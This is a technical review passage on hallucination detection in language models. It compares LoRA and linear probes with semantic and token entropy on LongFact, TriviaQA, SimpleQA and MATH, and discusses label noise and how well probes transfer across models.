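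Even the LoRA probe is not very reliable. When it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities in Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, it catches 72% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. The researchers also used a LoRA probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering risky questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10.

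### Semantic entropy for part of an answer

Semantic entropy is defined for repeated answers to one question, but an entity in the middle of a paragraph has no separate question. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations of the text before the entity, each up to about twice the entity's length, and asked GPT-4.1 which continuations entailed each other. They used the entropy over the resulting groups as the entity's risk score.

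Farquhar and colleagues had considered a similar approach and rejected it. If a model regenerates each sentence of a biography from the preceding text, one sample may describe the person's family and another their profession. The entropy is then high because the model could mention many things, not because it is uncertain about any of them. Starting just before the entity reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. After "She was born in", a continuation can give a year or a town, and after "Her books include", it can give any of several real titles. Prompts that ask for many details probably produce many such lists.

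Continuations can also agree because they copy an earlier error. If the model invents a name in its first paragraph and uses it again in the third, most samples will probably repeat it, so the entropy at the second mention will be low even though the name is false.

To avoid changing topics, Farquhar and colleagues split the finished text into factual claims and asked a language model to write questions that each claim would answer. For the claim that someone founded a company in 1998, one question might be when she founded it. The original model answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over all the questions for that claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the average entropy detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

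Including the original claim also makes the score depend on what the model wrote. If the three new answers agree but contradict the claim, the split is three to one and the entropy is 0.56. In the entity version, ten continuations that agreed on a different date would give an entropy of 0. Such a mismatch should be rare at a temperature of 0.1, since the model will usually have written its most likely date.

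*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a third version. It samples 25 complete answers to the prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy over these three groups is the claim's risk score. But if all 25 answers contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 supported it. An obscure claim that none of the other answers mentions also gets 0.

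The entity version is thus probably a weaker baseline than semantic entropy on short questions. It scored 19 points lower on LongFact than on TriviaQA for the smaller Llama model and 10 points lower for the larger one. However, the adaptation can't be the only reason, because token entropy also fell, by 20 and 13 points, although it involves no sampling or grouping. Token entropy may have the same problem with lists, but a third method does not. When the researchers asked the models whether a given sentence contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Errors in long answers therefore seem harder to detect without a trained probe, or the labels are noisier there. Obeso and colleagues did not test the question-based method on their entities, so we don't know how much the adaptation weakens the baseline.

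Estimating semantic entropy for each entity in a long answer takes a lot of computation. The median entity is five tokens long, and ten continuations add up to about 100 tokens. Checking every pair of continuations in both directions takes 90 entailment judgements. An answer with 50 entities would need up to 5,000 extra tokens and 4,500 judgements, while a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192 multiplications per token.

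### Short answers and mathematics

The comparison is fairer on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy is applied to a proper question. The linear probe beat semantic entropy by 14 points on Llama-3.3-70B but by less than a point on Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy beat both. TriviaQA was also part of the probes' training data, so these are in-distribution results.

The test was easier than usual because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed lucky guesses and most right answers with varied samples. On the remaining questions, a semantic entropy score depends mainly on the share of errors that are confident. If right answers never vary, as in the earlier formula for confident errors, the score of 0.810 for Llama-3.3-70B means that about 38% of its errors were confident, and the score of 0.910 for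 Llama-3.1-8B means that about 18% were.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how well the linear probe detects confident errors. Even if the probe ranked all of Llama-3.3-70B's varied errors above every right answer, it would need an AUROC of about 0.86 on the confident errors to reach 0.948 overall. It would need more if it ranked the varied errors less than perfectly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding minimum is only 0.54. The 70B estimate would be too high if GPT-4.1 had split some right answers into separate groups, because fewer errors would then be confident. Still, this is better evidence than the TruthfulQA experiments that a correctness probe can catch confident errors in a model's own answers, at least on familiar questions.

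The probes were trained on entities and trivia, not on whether a solution was right, so MATH tests a much larger change. Semantic entropy is also better suited to this task, because the researchers used a language model to extract the final result from each of ten sampled solutions and grouped only those results. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the linear probe scored within a point of each other, a difference too small to separate them with 500 problems. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe led by 7 points.

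On MATH, the probe's score for a response is the highest score of any token in it, so longer responses have more chances to score high. Wrong solutions may well be longer, as Braun and colleagues found for reasoning models. Length could therefore explain part of the probe's lead over semantic entropy, but it can't easily explain the lead over token entropy, because the researchers also scored token entropy by its highest value in the response.

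### Labels that penalise obscure facts

Counting unverifiable entities as hallucinated probably mislabels some true but obscure facts. The test labels come from the same process, so a probe's score improves if it learns to flag obscure facts. Semantic entropy is computed without these labels, so it can't pick up the annotator's habits from them.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 70 of 100 entities are right and 30 are wrong, and Claude flags all the wrong ones and 15.8% of the right ones, as in the Wikipedia test. It then labels about 41 entities as hallucinated, of which 11 are actually right. A detector that knew the truth about every entity would rank the 30 real errors above all the supported entities but would tie on the other 11. Its AUROC against Claude's labels would be

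$$\frac{30+0.5\times 11}{41}\approx 0.87$$

The LoRA probe scored 0.905 on LongFact. With this share of errors, it could exceed 0.87 only by predicting some of Claude's mistakes as well as the model's. The 0.87 limit would be higher if more of the entities were really wrong, and lower if Claude made more mistakes on ordinary answers than on passages from Wikipedia.

To check whether the scores depended on the annotator, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the test answers, and the probes' AUROCs rose by about a point. The probes had therefore not just learned the peculiarities of Claude Sonnet 4, but two models from the same company could easily share a tendency to reject facts that are hard to find online. The gap between the probes' 0.90 and semantic entropy's 0.71 is so large that label errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but the true difference is probably smaller.

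### Labels from another model's text

A correctness label applies to a piece of text, so researchers can reuse it with any model that reads the text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of the five models on that model's own answers, then used it to score the other models' answers. AUROCs on the other models' answers were typically within 2 to 4 points of those on the model's own. Probes on larger models did better on all the models' answers, although they also had more adapter parameters.

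The training text can also come from another model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 2 points of one trained on Mistral's own answers. The researchers published their labelled answers so that others could use them in this way.

Semantic entropy labels describe how one model's samples vary, so a developer should generate new ones for each model. Checking every entity with web search costs more at first, but the labels remain valid for later models.

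These probes don't seem to depend on the writer's own uncertainty, as in the tests by Srey and colleagues with other models as readers. But the reader may also be uncertain about the same facts, particularly if both models learned from similar text.

### The missing entropy probe

Obeso and colleagues compared probes trained on thousands of labelled answers with a sampling method that was trained on none. Their comparison shows that a probe with many detailed factual labels can beat sampling in long answers. They did not train a probe to predict semantic entropy, so the comparison does not show whether the same probe would have done worse with entropy labels.

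Good labels alone were not enough either. The researchers also used LoRA to train the models to classify whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination, but this worked only slightly better than prompting them without training. They note that a different prompt or dataset might have worked better.

A fair test would keep the hidden states, classifier and training text the same and change only the labels. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* did this for short questions. Both of its probes were logistic regressions with the same penalty, applied to the hidden state at the last token before the answer.

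A semantic entropy probe trained on the entity study's entropy scores would probably do worse than the linear probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.87. The entropy scores separate right from wrong entities with an AUROC of only about 0.71, so a probe that reproduced them closely would do little better. It might gain a few points by averaging out some of the sampling noise, but it would need much more than that to match the linear probe. Labels from the question-based method of Farquhar and colleagues would improve the entropy probe's chances, because they would not treat a list of real book titles as uncertainty.
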